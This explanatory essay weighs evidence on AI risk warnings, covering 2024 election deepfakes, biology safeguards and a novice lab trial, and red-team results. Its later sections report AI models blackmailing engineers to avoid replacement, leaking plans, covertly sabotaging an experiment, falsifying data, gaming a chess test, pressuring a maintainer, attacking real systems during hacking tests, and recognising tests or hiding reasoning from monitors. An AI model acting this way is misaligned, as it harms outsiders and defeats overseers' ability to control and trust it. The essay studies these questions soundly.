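OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 partly for fear of fake news. Five years later the fear returned on a much larger scale. Almost anyone could now clone a voice or fabricate a photograph with AI, and nearly half the world's population had a chance to vote in 2023 or 2024. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) collects predictions of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and cites two surveys. In one, 84% of people across eight countries worried about AI fakes. In the other, 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and false information. *The AI Election Panic* (Calvet-Bademunt, 2025) reports that Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians (realistic fabricated recordings or images) to an atomic bomb.

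Developers also feared that a chatbot would help somebody make a biological weapon. Neither harm has appeared on the feared scale, but it is much easier to find out why for elections.

### The elections of 2024

Companies and governments took measures against the misuse of AI in the 2024 elections. In February, 20 technology companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference, promising to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections. *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024) reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, required some political advertisers to disclose their use of AI, and that its image generator rejected 590,000 requests for pictures of leading politicians in the month before the American election. Google and OpenAI restricted their chatbots' answers to election questions late in the campaign, but their competitor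 Perplexity did not.

Some of the feared misuse happened. Jackson and Harper (2025), in *Promise and Peril*, point out that people had already used AI to spread disinformation, interfere in foreign elections and discourage voting. In January 2024 up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received a telephone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. But the counts that investigators made afterwards were low:

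| Where | What investigators examined | AI content they found |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's platforms, in major elections worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation | Under 1% |
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Items that professional fact-checkers examined | 1.9% |
| United States | Examples of election misinformation logged by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Britain | Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes | 16 confirmed cases |
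| European Union and France | Viral AI disinformation or deepfakes | 11 confirmed cases |

These figures probably understate the use of AI, because a fact-checker has to recognise a fake as AI-made before counting it. Meta's percentage is also hard to interpret because it compares AI content about politics and social topics with all fact-checked misinformation, apparently on any subject. Still, if investigators in India had missed four AI fakes for every one they caught, the share there would have been only about 5%.

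### Prevented or never likely

Clegg wrote that Meta's existing policies had "proved sufficient to reduce the risk", but he gave no comparison to support this. The 590,000 refusals show that people wanted pictures of politicians, but many may have wanted a joke, and one person could have made dozens of attempts. Anyone Meta refused could also go elsewhere. In August 2024 the social network X gave its paying users an image generator that readily depicted the candidates, so they could still do nearly everything that Meta's refusals prevented, and no wave of deceived voters followed.

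Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, came closer to separating a prevented harm from an unlikely one. For *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they examined every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They first judged whether anyone had meant to deceive, and found that in 39 of the 78 cases nobody had. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters.

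They estimated that producing something similar without AI, perhaps by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars in each of the 39 deceptive cases. "Cheap fakes" made without AI, such as a video of Kamala Harris slowed down to make her seem to slur her words, were also seven times as common as AI content in the News Literacy Project's collection and over 20 times as common in Bangladesh.

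People can make a misleading video without AI, for example by slowing down real footage, so an AI model's refusal to help does not stop them. If realistic fakes could swing elections and only AI safeguards were holding them back, people should already have swung elections with simple edits like this. Since they do not appear to have done so, the additional risk from AI looks small.

This argument has a gap, because the database contains only uses of AI that got past whatever safeguards existed. An impersonator could have recorded the Biden message, but nobody could hire enough impersonators to telephone a million voters and argue with each of them. The database cannot show whether safeguards stopped somebody from building an AI system to do this. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that making false content was never the hard part, because a propagandist still has to get people to see it, and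 those who believe it mostly agreed with its message beforehand.

Simon and Altay support that answer with evidence that does not depend on AI: an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans chose in general elections. No AI developer's safeguards restricted those campaigns, so their failure suggests that 2024 would probably have been quiet even without the new measures. Simon and Altay also published their doubts in 2023, before the elections that could have proved them wrong.

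Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong effects of AI on the elections but leaves room for subtle ones. A subtle effect could still decide a close race. If fakes persuaded one voter in 200 to switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the two would change by one percentage point, which is too little for polls to detect reliably.

*Generative Propaganda* (2025) attributes more to prevention. It draws on interviews with people who make political content, including influencers and consultants. They tended to make their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. If they are typical, deceptive fakes were held back largely by ordinary law and the fear of exposure, both far older than the Munich accord.

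The Biden call fits this explanation. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI Election*, the audio took 20 minutes and cost $1 to make, and the consultant who commissioned it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. PolitiFact adds that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Potential imitators may have feared the penalties or doubted that such a call would work.

The evidence favours the view that fakes were never likely to deceive enough voters to overturn elections across the world, which was the largest fear. Laws and concern for reputation probably reduced the number of deceptive fakes, while refusals by particular AI products added little. This conclusion applies to the kinds of fakes people could make in 2024, and it is weaker for systems that talk with each voter.

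### Elections since 2024

*Countdown to the Midterms* (Linzer and Harper, 2025) calls the lack of catastrophe in 2024 a "success" that people should not mistake for stability. "Success" implies that somebody's efforts produced the result, which is the point in dispute. The paper's warning about the future doesn't depend on that, because the technology and its users have changed.

Fakes have become more convincing, and campaigns have become more willing to use them. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fabricated news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She still won with 63% of the vote, though nobody knows whether the fake lost her a few votes. The same month, the US Senate Republicans' campaign committee published a deepfake of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. The video was labelled as AI-made and showed him speaking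 words he had really said to a reporter.

Newer experiments also weaken the argument that persuasion hardly ever works. In December 2025 Hause Lin and colleagues reported in *Nature* that conversations with a chatbot before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland had moved opposing voters by about ten percentage points, far more than an advertisement usually does. But the participants had agreed to take part in an experiment, and Simon and Altay had already criticized earlier studies of this kind because people might not give a chatbot so much attention in ordinary life.

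That objection depends on how many people talk to chatbots about politics. Simon and Altay cited a survey in which only 7% of respondents used generative AI for political news. Hendrix (2026) notes in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions of people now use chatbots to find and create election information. As that number grows, the limited misuse seen in 2024 becomes a less reliable guide to later elections.

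### Misuse that took other forms

A count of deceptive election fakes leaves out most of what people did with AI. In Argentina in 2023, both main candidates used it to make flattering pictures of themselves and mocking ones of each other. In Indonesia, cartoon avatars helped soften the image of Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, who won the presidency. Four of the 78 cases in WIRED's database were financial scams that used deepfakes of politicians. Simon and Altay also describe how fake nude images were used to humiliate and threaten women in public life.

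An investigator who looks only for the predicted harm can report that little happened while a different harm grows. Fake nudes, for example, could drive women out of politics even if they changed no votes and added little to a count of election misinformation.

Other kinds of misuse do not confirm the original warning. If any misuse could confirm any warning about misuse, no such warning could be proved wrong. Someone who predicted that deepfakes would overturn elections was wrong if people used them to harass women instead.

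### Biological safeguards as a precaution

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards than it had ever used, and said it did not know whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the decision. A model crosses the company's capability threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

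An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold that Anthropic could rule out its having crossed it. Opus 4 did clearly better on some related tests, and some outside testers said that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule it out. The company pointed out that its policy allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure a model needed. It released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under the ordinary standard.

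The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI programs that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of dangerous information, at first only about biological weapons. The company also paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers and made the model's parameters harder to steal. It said it acted before it was sure Opus 4 needed these protections because it wanted them ready when a model did need them, and because it expected to improve them by using them. It also said it might switch them off if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

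OpenAI reasoned similarly in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. It treated the system as highly capable in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Both companies added safeguards without proof that their models were dangerous. That makes sense when an attack could kill thousands of people and an unnecessary filter mainly obstructs some legitimate researchers. The safeguards are therefore not evidence that the models were dangerous, and a later finding that the models were harmless would not prove that the companies had exaggerated.

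### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the work of building a virus, using materials chosen for safety. The staff who judged the results did not know who had been given AI.

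The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks:

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Average forecast by experts and experienced forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

The group with AI did worse by one person, which is too small a difference to be evidence of an effect. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

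The researchers therefore pooled all five tasks in a further analysis after seeing the results. It suggested that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the true figure lay between 0.74 and 2.62, so AI might have slightly hindered beginners or more than doubled their chances. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, which makes a modest benefit more likely than none.

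The forecasters overestimated how many people with AI would complete the central tasks. If the true rate were the 27% they expected, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. But they may have been right that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, since that figure is still within the trial's range of estimates. The trial shows that the work was much harder for beginners than experts had thought, but it does not show that AI was useless to them.

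The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were off. The result is relevant to the 2025 decisions because classifiers were the main safeguard Anthropic had added. A model trained to refuse some requests can still do so with its classifier off, so the test may have removed only some of the safeguards. Refusals may rarely have mattered anyway, since the tasks used harmless materials.

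### What the trial says about 2025 and 2026

If beginners gained little from models without classifiers, the classifiers probably prevented few beginners from succeeding in the months after May 2025. The difficulty of laboratory work better explains why the feared misuse did not appear. This applies to people like the participants, but someone with more training, more time or more practice at questioning a model might have gained more, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so a real attempt could be harder.

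The trial's result is no reason to blame Anthropic or OpenAI for their caution. It appeared in February 2026, nine months after the release of Opus 4, and informed people had expected AI to more than double the success rate. The companies could not have known the result in May or July 2025, although they could have paid for such a trial earlier.

By the time a careful trial ends, developers have released stronger models. In this trial, participants had OpenAI's GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Some of the obstacles they met may remain even with better models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. Models also often made mistakes in a task that required exact analysis, but this obstacle may already be smaller, since Hong and colleagues note that newer, specialised systems make fewer such errors. The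 trial is therefore fair evidence about beginners using mid-2025 models, but poor evidence about the models of 2026.

The developers have kept their safeguards. In February 2026 OpenAI was still treating its newest models as highly capable in biology. Anthropic wrote that year that its policy had led it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers and that the stronger standard had proved feasible. If the standard is easy enough to keep, the case for precaution is stronger, but we still can't tell from this whether anybody would have used Opus 4 to make a weapon.

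### Open-weight models as an unprotected comparison

Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so these models could provide the unprotected comparison that closed models lack. If an open-weight model matches a protected model's dangerous abilities some months later and no harm follows, that counts against the original fear.

The wait is short by most estimates. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models took about three months on average to match the general ability of the best closed models. The British AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months in a report that December. By those figures, open-weight models would have caught up with Opus 4 between August 2025 and January 2026.

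Models with equal general ability can still differ in biology, because a developer may leave dangerous material out of the training data, or a model may do well on popular tests and badly on rarer tasks. A lag measured in another field, such as hacking, doesn't establish the lag in biology either. When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company trained a copy to be as dangerous in biology as they could. The copy still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI considered below its threshold for high biological capability. A year of harmless use of gpt-oss would therefore provide little evidence about the risk from a model above that threshold.

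A comparison also needs enough people who would cause harm if they could. Kapoor and Narayanan note that several news outlets feared a flood of misinformation when Meta released LLaMA, an early open-weight language model, in 2023, and say they have seen no evidence of large-scale persuasion since. That absence is informative because propagandists are numerous and can start using a new tool within days. Biological attackers are extremely rare and may need years, so a few years without an attack is weaker evidence. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent years and a great deal of money on biological weapons without killing anyone with them.

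| | Election fakes | Biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People who would try | Many, at almost every election | Very few |
| Time between getting a model and causing harm | Minutes to weeks | Probably months or years |
| Ability of open-weight models | Enough to make convincing fakes | Uncertain, and hard to test safely |
| What a quiet year shows about the danger | A good deal | Very little |

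Suppose somebody thinks it equally likely that freely available models will lead to one successful biological attack every 20 years on average or to none at all. One year without an attack should lower their belief in the danger only from 50% to 49%, and five such years should lower it to 44%. If an attack takes more than a year to prepare, the absence of one in the first year is no evidence against the danger.

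Failed and interrupted plots would give an answer sooner. Suppose that for every successful attack, the police uncover ten plots in which somebody seriously relied on such a model. If the danger is real, one of these plots should come to light every two years on average. Five years without any would lower the belief from 50% to about 8%. This calculation works only if governments find such plots and disclose what part AI played in them, because the public can't count plots that stay secret.

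## How alarming test results are read afterwards

When a red team gets a model to misbehave, the result shows that the behaviour can occur under test conditions, but not how often it would occur in use, which also depends on how common those conditions are. Suppose a model misbehaves in 96% of test runs. If one real task in a million resembles the test, the model will misbehave in about one real task in a million. If one in a thousand does, the rate will be a thousand times as high. Red teams usually measure how often the model misbehaves in the test but have no estimate of how many real tasks resemble it.

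If a developer claims that its model never threatens users, a single threat in testing refutes the claim. The developer may then retrain the model, and the next version may pass. People who look back at the first result have to decide whether the developer removed a danger or there was never much of one.

### The blackmail tests

In May 2025 Anthropic's researchers had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that the company would soon replace it with another AI system and that the engineer responsible for the change was having an affair. According to Entrepreneur's *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You*, the model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs.

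*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes a larger study of 16 models from several developers, which Anthropic published that June. In a similar scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

The Decoder reports that the researchers also varied the scenario, and many models still chose blackmail when the company was replacing them only to get better performance. In a test of corporate espionage, every model leaked confidential plans in at least some runs. Instructions not to endanger people or exploit private affairs reduced the harmful behaviour but did not end it. When a scenario contained no threat and no conflict of goals, the models mostly behaved safely.

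Anthropic did not present these rates as forecasts. Its researchers wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real work would usually offer better alternatives. They called another scenario, in which most models let an executive die, "extremely contrived". According to *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*, the researchers had also discouraged the models from discussing the threat with colleagues, and had seen no such misbehaviour in the real world.

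### Whether the scenarios were too contrived

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research of this kind with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe impressed her trainers by signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see.

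Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), see a similar problem in the blackmail study. The researchers who ran that study wrote the emails, removed the harmless options and put the model under pressure. The result shows that the model can produce blackmail, but it reveals little about the model's tendency to do so, because nobody knows whether it would have done the same in a less contrived scenario.

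Summerfield and colleagues argue that a sinister story can make an ordinary result look alarming. A model that receives conflicting instructions may waver between them. If the instructions concern two desserts, the wavering seems harmless, but if one of them is an order to shut down, researchers may report that the model resists shutdown. They compare the models to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't show how he behaves off stage.

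Defenders of the research reply that a red team's job is to find gaps in a developer's safety training, so it has to search for conditions under which the training fails. The comparison with an actor is also less reassuring if the actor has access to a company's email, because a threat sent in character still reaches its recipient. The blackmail study also included something like the control conditions that Summerfield and colleagues found missing in much of the field, since it tested models without a threat or a conflict of goals.

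The critics are right, though, that the percentages don't show how often models fail in general. Researchers who revise a scenario until models fail will report a high failure rate even if failure is rare across all the scenarios they could have written. The 96% describes only how Claude Opus 4 behaved in one scenario.

### Why later Claude models passed

For Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Teaching Claude Why*. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main problem was that nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of chat conversations in which the model had no tools such as email. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on patterns from the text it had first learned from, probably including science fiction about dangerous AI. One piece of evidence for this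 is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

This explanation partly supports the critics, since it implies that the model responded to the test as if it were the opening of a dramatic story. But a business could have given the same model access to a real inbox, which its training had not prepared it for either.

Kutasov and colleagues then gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training. They measured how often each copy misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime:

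| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in scenarios like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with explanations | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

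The last two methods both brought the rate down to about 1%, but training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in Anthropic's broader audits. A developer that relied on it would no longer see the problem in its tests, though most of the problem would remain. Training on advice also improved the results of a broader audit, even though the advice looked nothing like the tests.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the tests, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the tests without such training. But in situations far from those scenarios, Sonnet misbehaved much more often than Opus.

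heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports Anthropic's claim that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score, and describes the problem as solved. Kutasov and colleagues are more careful. They write that the 0% applies to their current tests, and that they cannot rule out other scenarios in which Claude would take harmful action on its own.

### Three explanations for a clean result

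A later model can pass a test that an earlier one failed because training removed a real tendency, because the original failure was an artefact of an odd scenario, or because the later model recognises the test. These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Evidence | Training removed a real tendency | The failure was an artefact of the scenario | The newer model recognises the test |
|---|---|---|---|
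| Newer models in new scenarios | They behave well | They behave well | They misbehave if they don't recognise the new scenario as a test |
| Older models in new, more natural scenarios | They misbehave | They behave well | They misbehave |
| Suppressing the internal signs of recognition in a newer model | No change | No change | Misbehaviour returns |
| Behaviour in real use | Older models misbehave more than newer ones | Neither misbehaves much | Newer models misbehave about as much as older ones |

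Repeating the original test no longer helps much. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which studies a way of prompting models to reason about ethics, repeated the blackmail and espionage scenarios with models from several companies, and none of the models committed the harmful act. The researchers had decided beforehand that such a result would not count as evidence against their method. They concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

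Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe new test scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one, an AI agent works for a fictional laboratory and has objected on ethical grounds to an experiment the laboratory is about to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of these it did so secretly while presenting the work as normal. None of the Claude models in this test interfered secretly, but Claude Opus 4.6 openly overrode the team in 13 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.5, which had scored 0% for blackmail, did so in 8.

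These failures make it harder to dismiss the 2025 results as an artefact of one story about an affair, since a very different story also led models to act against the people they worked for. They also suggest that Anthropic's training reduced secret misconduct more than open disobedience. The samples are too small to support much more, since a model that never misbehaves in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as about 16%. Lynch and colleagues warn that they were searching for failures and had adjusted the scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results can't be used to rank the models or estimate how often such failures happen in use.

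The experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 are better evidence about the cause of the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues started each experiment from the same older model and changed only the extra training, so that training must have caused the fall from 22% to 1%. Reading advice about other people's dilemmas probably didn't teach the model to recognise a blackmail test. Sonnet 4's initial training on text also ended before Anthropic published the blackmail study, so the model can't have learned about the scenario from that study. The evidence for Claude therefore favours the view that training removed a real tendency, at least in part. However, Anthropic ran these experiments itself, and outsiders can't retrain the model to check the results.

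### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. Researchers usually look for it in the chain of thought, the working text a model writes before it answers, by counting remarks that the situation may be a test. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much more often when it had stated that the situation was real. A model that became better at spotting tests could therefore improve its score without becoming safer.

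In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 not to break rules covertly. Its rate of covert rule-breaking in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often mentioned being tested, and experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert rule-breaking, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

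Awareness of being tested has since become common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo found mentions of a test in 41.1% of Astra's reasoning samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest setting for reasoning effort, the figure for Astra was 50.6%. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, warned that because Astra so often showed awareness of being tested, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra in either direction.

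For test awareness alone to explain why Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs and Sol in 36%, Astra would have had to recognise the test in more than 99% of runs. This rough estimate assumes that Astra would otherwise have falsified data as often as Sol, but never did so when it recognised a test. Across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned a test only about half the time. Either Astra really was less prone to falsify data, or it often recognised a test without writing so. The second explanation is a serious possibility, because OpenAI also found that Astra could control its chain of thought better than Sol and was less likely to write incriminating things there.

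OpenAI also ran a more realistic comparison. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to earlier models and had Astra and Sol each redo the final step. A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. References to a test appeared in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of tasks and in Sol's in 2.8%. But when OpenAI left out every task in which either model's reasoning contained such a reference, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

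This is better evidence that Astra had improved, since the tasks were real and most of the reasoning did not mention a test. But the monitoring program also relied on the chain of thought, so it may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's. Measuring a model's internal activity could avoid this problem. Researchers could look for a pattern in that activity that accompanies remarks about tests, suppress it, and see whether the model misbehaves more.

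### Tests without safeguards

A safeguards-off test can show what a safeguard holds back if the tester also runs the same tasks with the safeguard on. OpenAI did this with a set of instructions that tell its models when to stop and ask for the user's approval. The tasks took place in simulated workplaces that OpenAI had designed to provoke mistakes, such as unauthorised purchases or leaks of private data:

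| Model | Bad outcomes without the instructions | Bad outcomes with the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

A safeguard looks less valuable when another already prevents the same bad outcomes. The instructions prevented more than half of Sol's bad outcomes but few of Astra's, because Astra's training had left little for them to prevent. Someone who tested only Astra might conclude that the instructions had never been useful.

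AISI tested whether Astra would exceed its permission by attacking software projects outside the hacking exercise it was given. The simulated exercises were difficult, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be open by accident. Other AI models simulated the responses, so Astra could not reach any real system. Astra attacked outside projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out internet access.

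In a further report on 28 September 2026, UK AISI found that Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives rates of 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI's filters against hacking were switched off.

OpenAI's own test had given the opposite ranking. OpenAI took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and added a honeypot, a tempting but unauthorised way to get the answer. Sol attacked the honeypot in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI created the test after its agents had broken into another company's systems, and it says it did not train Astra on similar honeypots. Both results can be correct, because a model may respect a boundary in one situation and cross it in another, so any claim that Astra is safer than Sol has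 to specify the situation.

Safeguards-off tests have other limits. As in the trial with novices, switching off a filter leaves the model's safety training in place, so testers never see a completely unprotected model. In the simulation, Astra's reasoning also often raised the possibility that the environment was fake, and AISI does not yet know how this affected Astra's behaviour. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly identifies as fake, the results are much weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones.

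A model can also mistake something real for a simulation. According to OpenAI's report on Astra, in earlier security incidents models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking unauthorised actions. Recognising a test may make a model behave better if it thinks its conduct is being examined, but worse if it concludes that nobody can get hurt.

### The incidents of 2026

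In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

Something similar happened later that month in UK AISI's own tests, where models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI, and the rest involved another company's model, which Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Mythos 5. The attempts against real people and organisations failed, and AISI knows of no harm that resulted. When AISI announced its previous findings in December 2025, no model in its tests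 had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

People who took the blackmail tests seriously could see these incidents as confirmation. To judge that fairly, we have to compare what the tests suggested with what happened:

| | Blackmail tests of 2025 | Incidents of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | The company planned to replace the model, or its plans conflicted with the model's goal | Agents were working on difficult hacking exercises |
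| Apparent aim | To avoid replacement or protect the goal | To succeed at the exercise or learn how it was scored |
| Harmful means | Threats and leaks | Unauthorised actions against outside systems |
| People affected | Fictional | Real |

METR reported that the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI says its models misbehave in programming tasks mostly because they are too eager to finish the task and treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. It cites the Hugging Face incident as a severe example. Neither account describes a model trying to avoid being replaced.

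The incidents support the general warning that agents with access to tools may harm outsiders when permitted methods fail, but not the more specific idea that models will act to preserve themselves.

A less famous experiment predicted the incidents better. Researchers told models to beat a powerful chess program, and o3 tried to change the board position illegitimately in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues, who doubted many findings in this field, thought this one was warranted for o3. They also accepted that reward-based training can lead models to pursue a badly specified goal by harmful means, which is close to what METR and OpenAI later described.

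One incident outside a test came closer to blackmail. A volunteer who maintained matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected a change that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing his decision. Lynch and colleagues treat this as a real-world warning sign. The incident is evidence that an agent can try to coerce a real person, but one case can't show how often this happens.

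The July incidents are also poor evidence about ordinary use. AISI's testers had told the agents to act as hackers, disabled some safeguards and opened internet access so that the agents could download tools. The instructions named systems to leave alone but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. IT Brief UK reports that the tested versions were not commercially available. According to its technical report, quoted by Willison, AISI was also unsure how far the model had recognised that it was acting against real people.

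These conditions make the incidents more informative about the value of safeguards. The incidents show that agents without some of their usual restrictions can act against real targets, so the danger the restrictions guard against is at least partly real. To learn how much the restrictions prevent, investigators would have to repeat the exercises safely with the restrictions in place and compare the number of incidents.

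### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI later shelved a whole model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Because the public never used it, nobody can observe what a release would have led to.

Outsiders could still learn whether the evidence justified the decision, but OpenAI would have to publish how often GPT-6.1 and GPT-6 Astra each overstepped their permission in the same tests. GPT-6 Astra is the right comparison because OpenAI had already released it. If GPT-6.1 overstepped much more often, the case for holding it back would be strong. If the rates were about equal, the case would have to rest on the greater damage a more capable model could do. AISI or Apollo could check the figures if OpenAI kept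 the model and let them test it, preferably in their own scenarios.

Finding out how much harm the decision prevented would be much harder. In OpenAI's simulation of its employees' tasks, the monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra in 0.063% of tasks, or about 630 per million. If GPT-6.1 were flagged ten times as often, a million similar tasks would lead to about 6,300 flags. But a flagged model might have used a password without asking and done no damage, or it might have deleted a company's data. Monitoring would also have stopped some of the misbehaviour, and without real users, nobody can measure how much harm would have remained.

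Investigators can't fill this gap with evidence from other companies' models as easily as they can for a dangerous ability. If a rival releases a model equally good at hacking, they can observe what people do with it. But whether a model stays within its permission depends on how its developer trained it, so investigators would learn little about GPT-6.1 from a rival model's good behaviour.

If a retrained version of GPT-6.1 behaved well, that would not show how dangerous the original was. OpenAI might have removed a serious fault, or the original might have been less dangerous than the tests suggested. To find out, outsiders would need to test the original, and OpenAI would have to give them access. Other people could run the blackmail tests on Claude Opus 4 themselves because Anthropic sold access to the model and published the code for the tests.

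## Stating and recording a warning so that it can be judged later

The usual check on a forecast, comparing it with what happened, works badly for a warning that people act on. Suppose a hospital installs an alarm that flags patients who are likely to deteriorate. It flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 from deteriorating. Only 10 patients deteriorate, so the alarm appears to have been right for 10% of the patients it flagged, although the true figure is 40%.

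A much worse alarm could leave the same record:

| | Would deteriorate untreated | Saved by treatment | Actually deteriorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good alarm, good treatment | 40 of 100 | 30 | 10 |
| Poor alarm, useless treatment | 10 of 100 | 0 | 10 |

When preventive measures work, standard scoring rules favour the forecaster who underrated the danger. The Brier score, for example, is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), and a lower score is better. Suppose the event would happen to 40 of 100 patients without treatment, but happens to only 10 with it. A doctor who gave each patient a 40% risk scores 0.18, and one who gave each a 10% risk scores 0.09. If nobody had treated the patients, the first doctor would have scored better, with 0.24 against 0.33.

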